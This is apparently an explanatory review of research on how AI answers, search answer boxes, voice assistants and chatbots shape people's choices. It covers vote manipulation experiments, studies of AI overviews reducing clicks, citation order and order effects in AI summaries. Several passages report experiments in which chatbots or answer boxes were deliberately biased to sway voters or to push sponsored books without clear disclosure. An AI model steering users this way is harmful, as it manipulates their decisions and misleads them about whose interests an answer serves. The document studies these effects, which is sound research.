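A single answer can move opinions even when people see no ranking. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans, who chose between two candidates for prime minister of Australia before and after getting information about them. In two of the experiments, some people saw a search page with a box at the top that stated, for example, that Julia Gillard was "the better candidate". In the third, people asked a simulated voice assistant questions and heard the answers.

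The results use vote manipulation power, the percentage increase in a candidate's supporters, as in the search experiments.

| What people saw or heard | People given biased information | Vote manipulation power |
|---|---|---|
| Biased list of results | 208 | 44.1% |
| Biased list with a box favouring the same candidate | 213 | 48.7% |
| Balanced list with a biased box above it | 119 | 38.6% |
| One spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% |
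| Four spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% |
| Six spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% |

One spoken answer therefore had about the same effect as a biased list of 30 pages. For a candidate who starts with half the votes, a 43.8 per cent increase is a gain of about 22 percentage points, close to the gains in the San Diego search experiments. Adding the box to an already biased list made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25.

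These large effects depend on how little people knew about the candidates. Participants in the voice experiment rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. If someone has to choose between two strangers and has just heard that one has a more appealing policy, they have reason to choose that one.

Chatbots moved people with firmer views much less. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Kamala Harris supporters who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. That is a small shift for a whole conversation, although the figure isn't directly comparable with vote manipulation power.

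The box above a balanced list led more people to vote for the candidate it favoured, but people's ratings of the two candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not shift significantly in that candidate's favour. The box contained almost no information about either candidate, so people may have followed it without coming to think much better of the one it favoured.

People who noticed the bias in the box moved less towards the favoured candidate than those who did not, whereas in the list experiments those who noticed it moved further. Vote manipulation power for the box was 12.5 per cent among the 23 people who mentioned bias and 44.4 per cent among the rest. An open claim that one candidate is better may be easier to recognise as an opinion than a lopsided ranking, particularly when it appears above results that support both sides, but 23 people are too few to establish this.

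None of these experiments isolates the effect of order. In the one spoken answer the paper quotes, the assistant first said that the favoured candidate wanted closer ties with the United States, then that the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Americans could have preferred the favoured candidate because of the policy, the order, or both. Giving some people the same two sentences with the opponent first would separate the two effects.

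### Listening to the options

A person who hears a reply listing several hotels can't skip ahead to the third or look back at the first. The speaker sets the pace, and the listener has to remember the early options while hearing the later ones. Krosnick and Alwin predicted, but did not test, that people would favour the last option in these conditions.

Listeners can also interrupt, which helps the first option. In an invented example, a voice assistant names three equally good hotels to 100 people. Thirty interrupt to accept the first. Of the 70 who listen to the end, 28 choose the last hotel and 21 choose each of the others. The first hotel gets 51 bookings, the second 21 and the third 28. The assistant's logs would show a strong advantage for the first hotel, although the people who heard all three chose the last most often.

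We can't tell from the voice experiment with the Australian candidates which tendency is stronger, because the researchers never varied the order within an answer. In some groups, however, they made the second answer support the other candidate. Among people who asked four questions, this made almost no difference: the vote manipulation power was 59.2 per cent with the opposing answer and 59.5 per cent without it. Among those who asked six, it was 50.0 per cent with the opposing answer and 65.8 per cent without it. The opposing answer always came second, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have mattered more at the end.

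### Fewer clicks when the page has an answer

People click on fewer links when a search engine shows them an AI overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. The adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to those without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits with an overview and 16 per cent without.

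Overviews appear more often for some kinds of search, which could explain part of the gap in clicks. Google produced one for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same records, adjusting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. People were still significantly less likely to click when there was an overview, though the difference was smaller for longer searches.

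Google rejected Pew's findings, criticising the method and saying that the searches did not represent its traffic (PPC Land, *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*, 2025). A weakness of the method is that the researchers repeated the March searches in April to see which ones produced an overview, and the results may have changed in between.

A randomised experiment has since confirmed that overviews reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had Americans install a browser extension that removed the overviews for some of them. The 770 people in the two main groups made about 70,000 searches over two weeks. The table covers searches for which Google produced an overview.

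| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Agarwal (2026) gives a slightly larger effect in a later summary, with overviews reducing clicks by 39.8 per cent instead of 38.

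The overview made a difference only when it was at the top. This may not be a position effect, because Google chose where to put each overview and may put them lower for searches in which people want a website rather than an answer. Agarwal and Sen make the same point and say that only an experiment that varied the placement could show whether it caused the difference.

Hiding the overview also moved every link below it up the page. Clicks on the first link rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search when an overview at the top was hidden. The extra clicks may have come both from people who no longer had an answer and from people who now saw the link sooner. Ursu faced a similar problem with advertisements that pushed hotels down the page. Showing some users a plain box of the same size instead of the overview would keep the links in place and show how much the answer itself matters.

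### What a missing click means

Models of how people use ranked lists assume that someone who doesn't click an item either didn't see it or didn't like it. But someone who reads a conversational answer and leaves without clicking may have believed all of it, which search engineers call *good abandonment*. A traveller who reads that a particular hotel is the quietest might phone it or type its name into a booking site, and the search engine's log would record no click.

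Counting clicks can make a better page look worse, because people may leave without clicking when the page itself answers their question, which is called good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) gives two examples from tests of a search engine. In one, clicks rose while the estimated rate of good abandonment fell. In the other, a click-based measure got worse while estimated good abandonment improved, and people's longer-term use of the search engine showed no sign of a problem. Software predicts the rate of good abandonment, so neither measure shows directly whether people found what they wanted.

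People don't always stop at an AI answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared readers whose news searches returned AI answers with a control group without them. With AI answers, 32.1 per cent of searches led straight to an ordinary result, compared with 52.9 per cent in the control group. But 21.6 per cent were followed by another search, compared with 10.4 per cent in the control group, and about 21 per cent of searches ended the session in both groups. Readers with AI answers consumed fewer articles per search, but they searched so much more often that they consumed 5.9 per cent more articles overall.

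### Whether the first citation gets more clicks

An answer's cited sources resemble a ranked list more than the answer itself does, since they appear in an order and people can open them. In Pew's data, people opened a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with after 14.3 per cent of searches in the news study. People in the news study were looking for articles, while many people who use Google want only a fact, so neither figure applies to every kind of search.

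None of these studies reports whether people open the first cited source more often than the others. Pew recorded only the first three sources and didn't publish separate figures for them. It would also have had only about 160 clicks on cited sources to compare, if overviews appeared on 18 per cent of the 91,121 page visits, as they did for 18 per cent of searches.

Even a large log of clicks would be hard to interpret, because chatbots cite some sources more often than others. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the first source received an average of 25.5 per cent of the in-text citations in an answer. Readers therefore have more chances to click on that source, and it would probably get more clicks in total even if they ignored the order.

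The order of the sources is also a weak guide to their quality. In the same study, sources cited earlier had only slightly different scores from later ones on a commercial quality measure, and they were no more recent. Someone who opens the first source because it seems the most reliable is relying on an assumption from ranked lists that may not hold here.

### Wording, labels and trust

If wording matters more than order in a chat, remedies designed for lists may not protect people. On a search page, a "Sponsored" label gives readers a reason to discount a result's high position. In the book experiment, a label and an advance warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw a book was sponsored but did not connect this to the chatbot's arguments for it.

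The choices don't show that people trusted the chatbot's judgement. Participants could exchange their chosen book for one dollar, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Persuasion therefore changed which book people chose without making them value it noticeably more or less. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience than search page users, but no more confident that the book suited them.

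When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 3 points in the group with neutral wording. It barely changed in the search page group. People seem to have objected more to hidden promotion by a chatbot than by a search page, though most of those who had kept their book before the disclosure still kept it afterward.

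First-person wording could add to trust, since it makes software sound more like an adviser. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a humanlike style can raise trust and people's intention to buy. In their own audit, they measured how common this style is in ChatGPT's replies, but not how it affects readers. An experiment could show people the same recommendation as "my pick", as "widely rated the best" and with no endorsement, then ask what they believe and what they would buy.

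### What carries over from lists

Readers of chat replies still start near the beginning and often stop early. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's eye and mouse movements as they read replies from language models, and found that on average they gave more attention to the early part of a reply. With short replies they soon reached the end and reread the text, but with longer ones they spent more of their time near the beginning. An option named first in a long reply is therefore more likely to be read, as in the cascade model.

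The pattern also depended on the layout. When people saw two replies side by side, they concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, but in the left-hand one they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Measuring position by the number of preceding options would miss these differences. The Melbourne eye-tracking study also found that extra attention need not mean trust.

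Some evidence suggests that order matters even when people get all the text. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans four products, including a camera and a dog lead. For each product, participants first saw the shop's description. They then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, with the order of these two randomised. They rated the product after each step. The researchers made some summaries and reviews positive and others negative, so the two sometimes disagreed.

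The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people saw them first or second, and people sided more with the reviews when the two conflicted. Participants also found the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more.

Stopping early can't easily explain this difference, because the survey took everyone through both texts. The difference may be partly reasonable. Someone who has already read the reviews learns little from a summary that agrees with them and has grounds to doubt one that doesn't, while someone who reads the summary first still gets more detail from the reviews. Asking for a rating after the first text may also have made people reluctant to change their minds.

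Wang and colleagues varied the order of two kinds of text about a single product, not the order of rival products in one reply. Their result gives reason to expect that whatever a reply says first has an advantage, but it can't show how large that advantage would be for a hotel or phone listed before its rivals. What a chatbot writes first may also depend on the order in which it read its sources.
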